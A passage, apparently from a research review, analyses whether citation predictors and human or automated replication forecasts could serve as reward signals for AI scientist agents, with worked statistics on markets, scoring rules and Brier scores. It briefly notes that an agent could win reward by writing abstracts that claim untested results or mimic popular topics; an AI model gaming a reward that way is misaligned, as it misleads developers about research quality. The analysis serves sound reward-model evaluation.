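With a rank correlation of 0.619, MIRAI would then pick the more cited paper in 72% of random pairs. It would be right on 84% of pairs whose outcomes differed by at least one standard deviation. Citation counts do not follow this distribution exactly, but the example shows that 82.7% accuracy on selected pairs and a rank correlation of 0.619 on unselected papers could reflect similar skill.

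The imaginary forecaster would be right only 61% of the time on pairs less than one standard deviation apart. These pairs matter most under GRPO, because an agent's answers to the same prompt are likely to be closer in quality than two papers with a large citation gap.

The rule that answers must be right in both orders, however, makes Scientific Judge's accuracy look lower. Under this rule, guessing independently in each order would score 25%. If each pair appeared in only one order, the judge's expected accuracy would be between 82.7% and about 91%.

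However, the same rule can exaggerate what training achieves. A model that tends to choose whichever paper comes first will get many pairs wrong that it could otherwise judge correctly, so training can raise its score just by removing that bias. This probably explains much of the smallest model's rise from 5.3% to 61.9%, and may explain some of the larger models' gains.

Kale and colleagues sampled the five citation levels in nearly equal numbers, which gives the model enough examples of each. As a result, papers in the top level make up 17% of the test set, far more than they would in a normal year's output. If the model rated a normal year's papers, a larger share of its top-level predictions would be wrong.

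Suppose a detector flags 70% of top papers and wrongly flags 3% of the others (both rates are invented for illustration). The table shows the results if 17% or 1% of all papers are top papers.

| Out of 10,000 papers | 17% are top papers | 1% are top papers |
|---|---|---|
| Top papers | 1,700 | 100 |
| Top papers that the detector flags | 1,190 | 70 |
| Other papers that it flags by mistake | 249 | 297 |
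| Share of flagged papers that are top papers | 83% | 19% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second about four out of five flags are false alarms. The real share of top papers in Kale and colleagues' data may be closer to 1% than to 17%. They started from about a million papers, and their two samples together contain about 17,200 from the top level. Only that level fell clearly short of an equal share, which suggests they were running out of top papers. If they used nearly all of them, the real share is about 2%, and about 30% of the detector's flags would be correct.

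Li and Jacobson tested MIRAI on papers from 2024, keeping the natural proportion of highly cited papers. They used average precision to measure how well it found the most cited 5%. For each paper in that 5%, this metric takes the share of papers ranked at or above it that are also in the 5%, then averages those shares. A random ranking would score about 0.05. MIRAI scored 0.426, GPT-4o 0.179 and Hermes 3 0.151. MIRAI is much better than chance at finding highly cited papers, but many of the papers it ranks highly are not among them.

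### What the predictors may be reading

The predictors may be recognising popular topics rather than good work. MIRAI is especially prone to this because Li and Jacobson do not adjust citation counts for field. The 20 papers published between April 2025 and April 2026 for which it predicts the most citations all concern AI models, and eight have "Technical Report" in the title. The forecasts may well be right, since researchers often cite the report on a model they use. But an agent cannot gain a model's users by writing a similar abstract.

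Giving the reward model a research goal does not remove the problem. In Kale and colleagues' data, each goal comes from one paper and appears only with that paper's idea, so the model could do well by learning which goals attract citations. Giving it the goals without the ideas would test this. If the rank correlation stayed close to 0.756, the model's predictions would depend mostly on the topic.

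Tong and colleagues tested for the effect of topic more directly. They formed 245 pairs of papers from the same subcategory and year whose titles and abstracts were close in meaning, according to a separate language model. To hold author and institution partly constant, they formed another 541 pairs in which both papers shared a computer-science professor as an author and came from the same subcategory and quarter of the year. On both sets, training improved the 4-billion- and 30-billion-parameter judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

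These results make it unlikely that training taught the judge only to recognise broad topics or well-known research groups, but it may have learned finer cues. For example, one of two papers on similar subjects may use a currently fashionable method. Papers by the same professor may have different co-authors, and one may come from a large company's research group. The judge does not see the authors' names, but an abstract can reveal who wrote it. Some of the improvement may also come from the judge answering more consistently when the order of the papers is reversed. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls cannot remove every bias in citations.

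Neither control deals with claimed results. Abstracts usually report how well a method worked, and both Scientific Judge and MIRAI can use that information. In one pair from 2025, Scientific Judge correctly preferred a report on the language model Kimi k1.5 to a paper on formally verified machine learning, and its reasoning mentioned the report's claim to match OpenAI's o1. Such a claim, if true, is a legitimate reason to expect citations. But an agent proposing an untested idea can make the same claim, and a reward model that reads only the abstract cannot determine whether a result supports it. Kale and colleagues guard against this better by removing results, as long as the extraction catches them all.

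The judge's written reasoning also refers to reputation. The judge correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would have more citations than a paper on a tool for extracting structured information, and gave the report's "brand power" as a reason. This only suggests that reputation influenced the prediction, because a language model's explanation may not reflect what determined its answer. But it does show that the model associates reputation with citations, as expected after training on citation counts.

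A predictor may also detect real promise, such as a method that many people could use or an answer to a question that is delaying other work. This could explain why the judge chose Open3D over a network for a single 3D task, but the judge also had information about how successful Open3D had become. Separating promise from popularity would require ideas that address the same goal, appeared at the same time and make no claims about results, and a record of how each one fared.

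An experiment by Li and Jacobson gives some indirect evidence. They had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 research proposals, each combining an older paper with a recent one, and used MIRAI to select the best. GPT-5.4 then compared the winner with a single proposal written without selection. Over 300 trials, it rated MIRAI's choices 0.82 points higher for significance on a ten-point scale and 0.24 points higher for clarity. Its ratings for novelty and technical soundness did not detectably differ. When Claude Haiku did the selecting instead of MIRAI, scores rose on all four criteria.

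This suggests that MIRAI detects how much a proposal would matter to other researchers, but not whether it is original or sound. The evidence is limited because the ratings come from a single language model, which may share Claude Haiku's preferences. MIRAI also helped choose the recent papers that the proposals drew on, so some of the gain in significance may come from better source papers.

### From citations to review scores and online attention

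Tong and colleagues also tested whether a judge trained only on citations could predict other measures of a paper's reception. On 611 pairs of ICLR submissions, the 30-billion-parameter version picked the paper with the higher average review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. On 599 pairs of arXiv papers, it picked the one with more online attention 86.3% of the time, up from 78.1%. They measured online attention with scores from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents.

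Tong and colleagues interpret this as evidence of transferable scientific judgement. Reviewers, citing authors and the online public respond to papers differently, so a model that learns from only one of these responses but predicts all three may have learned something about the quality they all reflect. The ICLR result supports this view more strongly, since reviewers read the full paper and score it before most of its citations arrive.

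The other interpretation is that all three measures partly reflect popularity. A fashionable topic or a well-known model can attract readers, citations and enthusiastic reviews at the same time. Tong and colleagues point out that Altmetric scores measure attention rather than quality, so success in predicting them fits this interpretation at least as well. And if the paper with more attention usually has more citations too, a judge that predicts only citations will also score well on attention.

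The choice of ICLR pairs weakens the case that the model has general judgement. Tong and colleagues first removed papers whose reviewers were unsure or disagreed widely. They then took the top and bottom 10% of the remaining papers in each year and paired high with low, without matching by topic. The median gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, much wider than in most real decisions. One pair set a theoretical analysis of graph neural networks, with an average score of 10, against a method for building a list of emotional words in Amharic, with an average of 0. A model could get pairs like this right just by knowing which subjects suit the conference.

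Pairs of papers on which reviews and citations disagree would be more informative. Researchers could match two papers by topic and date, one with better reviews and the other with more citations, and ask the judge which had the better reviews. If it consistently chose the more cited paper, that would suggest it had learned to predict popularity. If it could identify the better-reviewed paper, its training on citations would have taught it something about quality apart from popularity.

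## Predicting replication: surveys and markets of human forecasters

Acceptance, review scores and citations depend on what other researchers think of a paper, whereas replication depends on the result of testing its claim in new data, so a fashionable topic doesn't help. This makes replication an attractive target for training an agent to write true papers. Since 2012, researchers have asked people to forecast replications in psychology, economics and neighbouring fields, using surveys, in which each person states a probability, or prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcome.

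### How a replication market works

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) analysed markets in which a contract paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it did not. The organisers gave participants tokens to trade with and exchanged their earnings for money at the end. A trader who thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating expects a contract to pay 0.7 tokens on average, so she expects to profit by buying below that price and selling above it. Researchers therefore treat the price as the group's estimate of the probability. The estimate is only approximate, because a trader who is cautious or short of tokens may stop trading before the price reaches her own estimate.

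With only a few dozen traders, a buyer may not find a seller. The organisers therefore used an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. Their formula was the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. If q is the net number of contracts the program has sold on a claim, the current price is:

p = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

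A trader who moves the total from q₁ to q₂ pays C(q₂) − C(q₁), where C(q) = b ln(e^(q/b) + 1). The constant b determines how many contracts it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so q is 0 and the price is 0.5. Our trader buys until the price reaches her estimate of 0.7, which takes 100 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 84.7 contracts. They cost her 51.1 tokens, an average of 0.60 each. If the claim replicates, she receives 84.7 tokens and gains 33.6; if it fails, she loses the 51.1. Her expected gain is therefore 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about 8.2 tokens. She does best to stop there, because any further contract would cost more than the 0.7 tokens she expects it to pay. The next trader may disagree and push the price back down. The organisers cover the market maker's loss in return for the traders' information, and that loss is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 tokens,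 however much people trade on this claim.

Traders do not have to do this arithmetic themselves. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), participants could enter a probability, and the software suggested a trade that moved the price part of the way towards it. Each participant received points worth $50 but earned nothing from points they never traded.

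Such markets absorb information quickly. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 65% of the total reduction in error came in the first hour of trading, and late trades mostly added noise.

### Paying forecasters for claims that nobody tests

SCORE, DARPA's program on forecasting replication, needed predictions for about 3,000 claims, far more than anyone could replicate. An ordinary prediction-market contract on an untested claim would never pay out. Replication Markets, one of the program's two human forecasting teams, therefore had to reward forecasts even when the outcome might never be known, as developers of AI scientist agents also have to do. Its recruitment notice, *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), promised more than $100,000 in prizes to the most accurate of an expected 500 forecasters.

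The team solved the problem differently in its surveys than in its markets. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes how the team applied both solutions to 100 preprints in a smaller study within SCORE.

In the surveys, participants gave probabilities for claims in batches of ten. The team scored them by surrogate scoring, which replaces the unknown outcome with a guess based on other participants' forecasts, then corrects for how often such guesses are wrong. Suppose the guess is wrong 30% of the time, whether or not the claim would replicate. For any forecast, the corrected error is:

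(0.7 × squared error if the guess is right − 0.3 × squared error if it is wrong) / (0.7 − 0.3)

A forecaster who gives a claim an 80% chance of replicating has a squared error of 0.04 if the claim would replicate and 0.64 if it would not. The corrected error is −0.41 when the guess is "replicates" and 1.09 when it is "fails". For a claim that would replicate, the guess is right 70% of the time, so the corrected error averages 0.7 × (−0.41) + 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.04, the same error the forecaster would have received after a real replication. Because a single corrected error can be far from the real one, the scores are a fair measure of accuracy only when averaged over many claims.

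The team could therefore pay people as soon as the forecasts were in. The top four in each batch of COVID-19 claims won $80, $40, $20 and $20. But the organisers must estimate the 30% from how participants' answers agree, which works only if their errors are independent. When most participants share a false belief, surrogate scoring rewards the others for sharing it too.

In the markets, the team cancelled contracts on claims that nobody tested and multiplied the payoffs on the rest. If replicators test one claim in 20 and each settled contract pays 20 times as much, traders earn the same on average from a good forecast as they would if every claim were tested, but their earnings depend more on luck.

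### SCORE's claims and the repliCATS groups

SCORE's 3,900 papers came from 62 journals in fields including criminology, education, finance and psychology. The Center for Open Science, a US nonprofit, coordinated the sampling of claims and the replications. Besides the two teams that used human forecasters, three groups built automated ones.

The other human team, repliCATS, worked from the University of Melbourne under Fiona Fidler. Instead of a market, it used a structured group discussion called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In the study of COVID-19 preprints, participants worked online in groups of four to six, under avatars that hid their identities:

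1. Each participant reads a summary of the claim with its main statistics and the abstract, and can open the full paper.
2. Privately, they give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability of replication, and write down their reasons. Asking for the bounds first encourages people to think of reasons on both sides.
3. They see the other members' numbers and reasons, and discuss them by text chat.
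4. They give a second set of estimates, again privately, so that nobody has to defend an earlier position in front of the group.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically into one probability.

repliCATS asked participants whether each claim would replicate by the usual criterion, a significant effect in the original direction. They were told to assume a replication large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect 50–75% as big as the original. The more experienced participants received $200 for assessing ten claims, regardless of accuracy, so repliCATS could pay them without knowing any outcomes.

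At that rate, the 98 experienced participants cost about $196 per claim, and collecting their judgements took three weeks. Scoring the 140,000 ideas in one pass of Kale and colleagues' training would cost about $27 million. Human forecasts are more useful to a developer for training or testing an automated forecaster than as a direct source of reward. Replication Markets told its recruits that it would release anonymised data for training AI models.

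### What the replications found

Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims* (2021), presents the plan for analysing the 3,000 forecasts but does not report their accuracy, because the pandemic had delayed the replications.

In the results published in 2026, 49% of the 164 papers with completed replications replicated by the usual criterion. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, another 10% produced a significant result in an opposing pattern, and 40% produced no significant effect. The median effect size, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation explained, which fell from about 6% to 1%.

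The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so few of the failures can be explained by replications too small to detect such an effect. But the original effects were probably exaggerated, because the project replicated only positive results. In a study of 60 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.25 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, the study can report a significant positive result only when chance inflates the effect to at least two and a half times its real size.

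Gordon's thesis reports that forecasters expected replication rates to differ between fields and to rise over time. The rates observed in SCORE ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance (P = 0.76), and there was no significant trend by year of publication (P = 0.14). Some disciplines had very few replications (education had 13 papers), so real differences could have been missed.

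SCORE judged replication success by thirteen criteria, and the median correlation between pairs of them was 0.51. A model that perfectly predicted one criterion would often be wrong about another.

### How accurate SCORE's forecasters were

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared forecasts from Replication Markets and repliCATS with the results of 37 independent, high-powered replications. Each team had a median AUC of 0.76, where AUC is the chance of ranking a replication that succeeded above one that failed. With any probability above 50% counted as a prediction of success, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%.

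With 37 cases, those percentages correspond to 27 and 25 correct predictions, and a difference of two claims is too small to show which method is better. The standard error of a proportion p from n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 7.3 percentage points for Replication Markets. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which allows for the small sample, runs from 57% to 85% for Replication Markets and from 51% to 80% for repliCATS. The AUC is also uncertain. If about half of the 37 claims replicated, its standard error is about 0.08, and the interval is roughly 0.60 to 0.92. Both teams probably did better than chance, but the data are compatible with anything from slight to impressive skill. Measuring an accuracy of 73% to within five points either way would take about 300 replications, nearly twice as many papers as SCORE replicated.

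The Center for Open Science announced higher success rates, 76% and 78% (28 and 29 correct predictions out of 37), each "by best performing metric". Mody and colleagues report ranges of 68–76% for Replication Markets and 59–78% for repliCATS alongside their medians, and the announced figures are the upper ends of those ranges. The announcement lists repliCATS first, which would give it the 76%, so the two figures are probably in the wrong order.

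The medians are the better guide, because choosing the best variant after seeing the outcomes makes a method look more accurate than it will be on new claims. The data release *repliCATS-SCORE* includes 38 methods of combining the group members' judgements, so there were many variants to choose from.

### Other studies of human forecasts

Gordon and colleagues pooled four earlier projects covering 103 findings. The markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and the surveys 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. Market prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58, and average survey answers at 0.56. A survey costs less to run than a market, and in this data it ranked the findings almost as well.

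Accuracy varied widely between the four projects. The markets were right on 11 of 18 economics experiments and 18 of 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues ran the second set (*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, 2018). When a paper contained several studies, they replicated the first one with a significant result, whereas two earlier projects had chosen the last. They worried that if replicators always tested the last study, authors would put their most reliable one there. Human researchers might therefore adapt to a known test without becoming more reliable overall.

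The pooled markets were much better at predicting failures than successes. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.5, 28 failed to replicate, but about a third of the findings priced higher also failed. Traders were too optimistic, with an average price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Some of the apparent optimism may be because the replications in two of the projects were too small to detect weaker effects.

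A decision market also uses its prices to choose which claims to test. The Center for Open Science's *Decision Markets Predict Replicability of Online Experiments* describes one that covered 41 experiments. The organisers replicated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two picked at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The difference is clear, but the design leaves out nearly all the claims with mid-range prices, where forecasting is hardest.

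The studies of COVID-19 preprints and of classic findings had weaker results. Of the 100 preprint claims, 29 were tested in a replication large enough to count, and 19 of those replicated. Final market prices were on the right side of 50% for 20 of the 29. The repliCATS-style groups did no better, and their estimates correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.25 for experienced participants and 0.18 for beginners). Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

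Chandrashekar and colleagues covered 28 well-known experiments in social psychology and decision making. The markets predicted that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43 (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). It was 0.08 in the first round of 12 studies and 0.56 in the second round of 16, which shows how unstable such figures are in small samples. The markets' Brier score was 0.22, compared with 0.245 for a forecast that gave every study the overall replication rate of 57%.

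The table compares the markets with two simple rules. One always predicts whichever outcome turned out to be more common. The other uses only the original study's p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect.

| | Gordon and colleagues | COVID-19 preprints | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings tested | 103 | 29 | 28 |
| Replicated | 49% | 66% | 57% |
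| Average final price | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Market right | 73% | 69% | 64% |
| More common outcome right | 51% | 66% | 57% |
| p-value rule right | 73% | 76% | Not calculated |

When SCORE's 37 claims are added to these three sets, markets predicted 140 of 197 outcomes correctly, or 71%, with a margin of error of about six points. Human forecasters can clearly tell sound findings from unsound ones to some extent, but they are wrong about more than a quarter of them. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts should complement replications rather than replace them.

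### What forecasters use

The table raises the question of whether human forecasters add anything to what the p-value already shows. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. The counts behind these rates imply that a rule predicting replication only when the p-value was 0.005 or less would have been right on 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the markets.

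The p-value is useful because it indicates how likely a repeat of the study is to give another significant result. Suppose the true effect is as large as the observed one and the replication has the same number of participants. The chance of another significant result is then about 50% if the original p-value was 0.05, and about 80% if it was 0.005. Replications usually have more participants, which raises these chances, but true effects are usually smaller than published ones, which lowers them.

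Replication Markets based its starting prices for the COVID-19 claims on the original p-values. Contracts started at 0.8 if the p-value was 0.001 or less, at 0.4 if it was between 0.001 and 0.01, and at 0.3 if it was higher. The starting prices were on the right side of 50% for 22 of the 29 replicated claims, and the final prices for 20. An average of 16 people traded on each claim, and their trading apparently did not improve on the starting prices, although a difference of two claims could easily be luck.

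The case for human judgement is stronger in the pooled data, where market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups. Traders could make finer distinctions than a rule with two categories. In *replication markets*, his blog notes on the project he led, Charles Twardy observes that simple models based on p-values or on a paper's text do nearly as well as markets but make different predictions. He thought 80–90% accuracy should be possible, partly because traders in the early markets got no feedback to learn from. SCORE's results did not reach that level.

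Forecasters also respond to how surprising a claim is. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 prominent findings, to see whether intuitively plausible findings replicate more often. Their predictions were right 58% of the time, which suggests that common sense about human behaviour has some predictive value. In the published version, accuracy reached 67% among participants who also learned how strong the statistical evidence was.

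The evidence on sample size is less direct. SCORE gave forecasters the sample size, p-value and effect size where the papers reported them. Sample size ought to help, since a significant result from a small sample is more likely to overstate the effect. But forecasters could see all these cues at once, so we can't tell from their accuracy how much weight they gave to each.

Training in research seems to make little difference to forecasting accuracy. In the study of COVID-19 preprints, the experienced participants had published eight papers on average and scored 11.9 out of 22 on a quiz about statistics and research practices. The beginners were undergraduates who had published almost nothing and scored 6.6. The two groups were similarly accurate, and quiz scores did not predict who would forecast well. None of the participants were specialists in all the topics, which ranged from humour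 during the Italian lockdown to the severity of COVID-19 in older Mexican adults, so the study cannot show whether specialists would do better.

Accuracy also depended on the kind of test. After discussion, the experienced groups classified 72% of claims correctly when replicators had collected new data, but only 54% when they had used an existing dataset. Forecasting appears to become harder as the test differs more from the original study. In another DARPA program, researchers took 22 predictions from established social-science theories and tested them in a new setting. Surveys and markets were both right half the time, which is no better than chance.

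## Predicting replication: automated systems

Human forecasts are slow and expensive to collect. An automated system could score a paper in seconds, and SCORE funded three teams to build such systems. The teams had some reason for optimism, because earlier models had forecast replications about as well as prediction markets.

### Earlier results

*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) trained statistical models on four large replication projects in psychology and economics. In cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, the models were right 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77. In a preregistered test on a separate replication project, they were right 71% of the time, with an AUC of 0.73. The useful features included the sample size, the effect size, and whether the claim concerned a single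 variable or an interaction between two.

*Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 2019 dataset has 131 replications. It also cites a 2020 model by Yang, Youyou and Uzzi that reached 69% using only the words of each paper.

### How SCORE's systems reach a score

Synthetic Markets, which Sarah Rajtmajer led at Pennsylvania State University, is a replication market in which all the traders are programs, or bots. Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues (2022), in *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work*, describe a prototype, and Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, a later version. The later version works as follows:

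1. Software reduces a paper to 41 features, such as its p-values, sample size, citations, funding, authors' records and journal.
2. Each bot represents a past paper with a known replication result. If that paper replicated, the bot buys only "will replicate" contracts; if it failed, the bot buys only "will not replicate" contracts.
3. A bot buys when the new paper's features are close enough to those of its own paper. How close they must be depends on the current price.
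4. Each purchase moves the price under the same market scoring rule that the human markets used. The final price of a "will replicate" contract is the paper's score.

During training, bots that make a profit stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves. The system in effect checks whether a new paper looks more like past successes or past failures.

The prototype was right on 89% of the papers it scored, but it scored only 68 of 192. For the other 124, no bot had a similar enough paper to start trading. With random guesses on those papers, overall accuracy would have been about 64%. Low coverage is a particular problem for a reward model, which has to score everything an agent produces, including work unlike any earlier paper.

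TwoSix Technologies developed A+ under James Gentile. Gelman and colleagues, including Gentile, describe the company's early approach. The software converts a PDF to text and labels each paragraph by section, such as introduction, methods or results. A language model finds details such as the number of participants, how the researchers paid them and why they excluded any. Simple pattern matching extracts the statistical tests, and other programs measure how readable, subjective and positive the writing is. The software then links each study in the paper to its own sample, tests and claims, so that a small sample in one study need not count against another.

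The system makes its prediction with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right on 10 of 11 psychology papers, compared with 7 for a rule that always predicted failure. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 62% to 98%. The forest used only two features here, the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size, so the test didn't measure the value of the more elaborate analysis.

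MACROSCORE, from Jay Pujara's team at the University of Southern California, uses a statistical model to estimate confidence in a claim. The model draws on a knowledge graph, a network of linked records, that the team built from more than 250 million academic papers. The links show who wrote each paper and which papers it cites, and the records hold details such as sample and effect sizes. Cohen's *The Reproducibility Crisis in Science*, an article from the team's own institute, quotes Pujara as saying that combining both kinds of information worked much better than using either alone. The project's website, MACRO-SCORE's *Scoring Scientific Research*, also promised techniques to withstand "gaming attacks", or attempts to manipulate the scores.

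These designs suit published papers better than an agent's new ones. About half of Synthetic Markets' 41 features describe a paper's later citations, its authors' records or its journal. A paper an agent has just finished has none of these. MACROSCORE's network of authors and citations would be similarly uninformative.

### Learning from experts instead of outcomes

SCORE had human forecasts for thousands of claims but replication results for very few. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams developed the three systems to predict experts' assessments of replicability rather than replication results. The systems' scores matched the distribution of human judgements modestly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that did not.

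Part of the explanation may be that errors accumulate when a system imitates an imperfect forecaster. Suppose a system's scores carry no information about replication beyond what they share with the experts' estimates. Its correlation with the outcomes is then the product of two others:

r(system, outcome) = r(system, experts) × r(experts, outcome)

SCORE's human teams had a median AUC of 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation with the outcomes of about 0.45 if the estimates follow a bell curve and half the claims replicate. If a system's scores had a correlation of 0.4 with the experts' estimates (a figure invented for illustration), their correlation with the outcomes would be 0.18 and the system's AUC would be about 0.60. With 37 replications, the number used to test the human teams, the standard error of that AUC would be about 0.09, so the system's performance would be hard to distinguish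 from chance.

Automated reviewers that learn from human scores have the same limit. Imitating experts can also pass on their biases, such as the excessive optimism of traders in the earlier markets.

The Center for Open Science concluded that none of the three systems was consistently effective, and that this is a reason for some caution about the earlier successes. Two of its researchers were slightly more positive in interviews with The New York Times (2026). Brian Nosek, its executive director, said that AI was picking up "some kind of signal" but would have to become much more accurate before it could be used on its own. Andrew Tyner called the performance "still not that impressive".

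### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* was a public competition with three rounds between October 2025 and June 2026. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. They received several hundred past replication results for training and gave each new claim a probability of replicating. Each team could submit up to three sets of predictions per round, and only its best set counted, which somewhat inflates the scores.

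| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Source of the replications | SCORE | SCORE | Replicability Project: Health Behavior |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate in the top and bottom fifths of predictions | 4 points apart | 78% and 33% | 61% and 29% |

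For round 1, the Center for Open Science gave teams the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. SCORE had not yet published the outcomes, so nobody could look them up. Every team did better than random numbers between 0 and 1, which have an expected Brier score of 0.33, but none did better than answering 50% every time. About half the claims replicated at every level of predicted probability, so the predictions contained almost no information about which claims would replicate.

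The organisers then released the outcomes from round 1 as training data. In round 2, every team's best set beat 0.25. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, the organisers' preprint on the first two rounds, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and the median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models matched some earlier attempts to predict the same claims and beat others. Predictions centred on about 0.6 for claims that replicated and about 0.5 for claims that failed, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The Center for Open Science said that automated prediction would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research.

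Round 3 moved to health behaviour. Teams submitted predictions for 46 claims, of which 41 had completed replications. Just over half the teams beat 0.25, and several scored much worse.

The reports on the individual rounds do not describe the winning methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in round 2 came from the new training data rather than from better models or new teams. The rules require every team to publish a description of its methods, and the Center for Open Science has promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026, including a comparison with SCORE's automated systems.

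### The three parts of a Brier score

A Brier score can rise because the forecaster has become worse at telling claims apart, or because the probabilities are too high or too low. To separate these causes, statisticians group the claims that received the same forecast. If group k contains a share w of the claims, received the forecast f and replicated at the rate o, and the base rate is b, then:

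Brier score = b(1 − b) − Σ w(o − b)² + Σ w(f − o)²

The first term is uncertainty, which depends only on the base rate and is highest when half the claims replicate. The second is resolution, which measures how far the groups' replication rates differ from the base rate. Higher resolution is better because it lowers the score. The third is calibration error, the gap between the forecasts and the groups' actual replication rates.

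The table applies the formula to an invented forecaster who gives half the claims a high probability and the other half a low one.

| | Familiar field | New field, same forecasts | New field, bolder forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the two halves | 70% and 40% | 70% and 40% | 90% and 20% |
| Actual replication rates | 70% and 40% | 61% and 31% | 61% and 31% |
| Base rate | 55% | 46% | 46% |
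| Uncertainty | 0.2475 | 0.2484 | 0.2484 |
| Resolution (subtracted) | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Calibration error (added) | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0481 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.234 | 0.274 |

The forecaster separates the two halves equally well in all three columns. In the second column, every forecast is nine points too high because the base rate has fallen from 55% to 46%, but this adds only 0.0081 to the score. In the third, the forecasts are also too extreme, and the score is worse than that of a constant 50% forecast.

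### Why round 3 went worse

Uncertainty was almost the same in all three rounds, so it cannot explain the decline. The Center for Open Science attributes part of the decline to lower resolution and probably a larger part to poorer calibration. Teams had seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected about 55% of the new claims to replicate. Claims with the highest predicted probabilities also replicated much less often than predicted, as in the table's third column.

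A rough calculation suggests that resolution may have mattered as much as the change in base rate. If the middle three-fifths of predictions had the average replication rate, the top and bottom fifths give a resolution of 0.2 × (0.23² + 0.22²), or about 0.020, in round 2 and 0.2 × (0.15² + 0.17²), or about 0.010, in round 3. The gap in replication rate between the top and bottom fifths shrank by less than a third, but resolution halved because it depends on squared differences.

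With a resolution of 0.010, even perfectly calibrated forecasts in round 3 would have scored about 0.239. If teams expected a base rate of 55%, the score would have risen to 0.247, and a little overconfidence would have pushed it above 0.25. In round 2, perfectly calibrated forecasts would have scored about 0.227, which is further below 0.25. The expected base rate could therefore have pushed some teams' scores above 0.25, but it cannot explain the very high scores.

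All these explanations are tentative because the sample is small. With 41 claims, the 95% confidence interval for the replication rate runs from about 32% to 61%, so health behaviour may have the same underlying rate as SCORE's fields. On 41 claims, the Brier score of the forecaster in the table's second column would have a standard error of about 0.024, and would be worse than 0.25 by chance about a quarter of the time. Since all the teams predicted the same claims, a few unusual results could have worsened many teams' scores at once.

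The change of field may also have reduced resolution, if cues the models learned from SCORE's claims were less useful in health research. The challenge's results are not enough to separate this effect from chance. A developer scoring an agent's papers would face a larger change, from human work to machine work. Under GRPO, lower resolution would do more harm than poor calibration, since errors shared within a group cancel out.

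### A market of people and bots

Chakravorti and colleagues tested whether people could improve on the bots by trading alongside them. They trained the bots on 402 replication outcomes and held out 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The outcomes for those 30 claims were unpublished when the markets ran in April 2023. Ninety-seven researchers took part. In each 12-hour market, each person had $25 to trade with and each bot had $500. The team ran bot-only and mixed markets for all 30 claims, and people-only markets for the 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology.

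The bots' final prices all lay between 0.61 and 0.76, so the bots predicted that every claim would replicate. Seventeen of the 30 did, so the bots were exactly as accurate as a rule that always predicts success. A July 2026 review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, pointed out this pattern and argued that beating such bots is weak evidence in favor of a mixed market.

The prices that Chakravorti and colleagues published give the following results, counting any price above 0.5 as a prediction of success:

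| | Bots alone | People and bots | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 30 claims | 17 | 16 | Not run |
| Brier score, all 30 claims | 0.249 | 0.246 | Not run |
| Correct, 15 shared claims | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Brier score, 15 shared claims | 0.262 | 0.258 | 0.244 |

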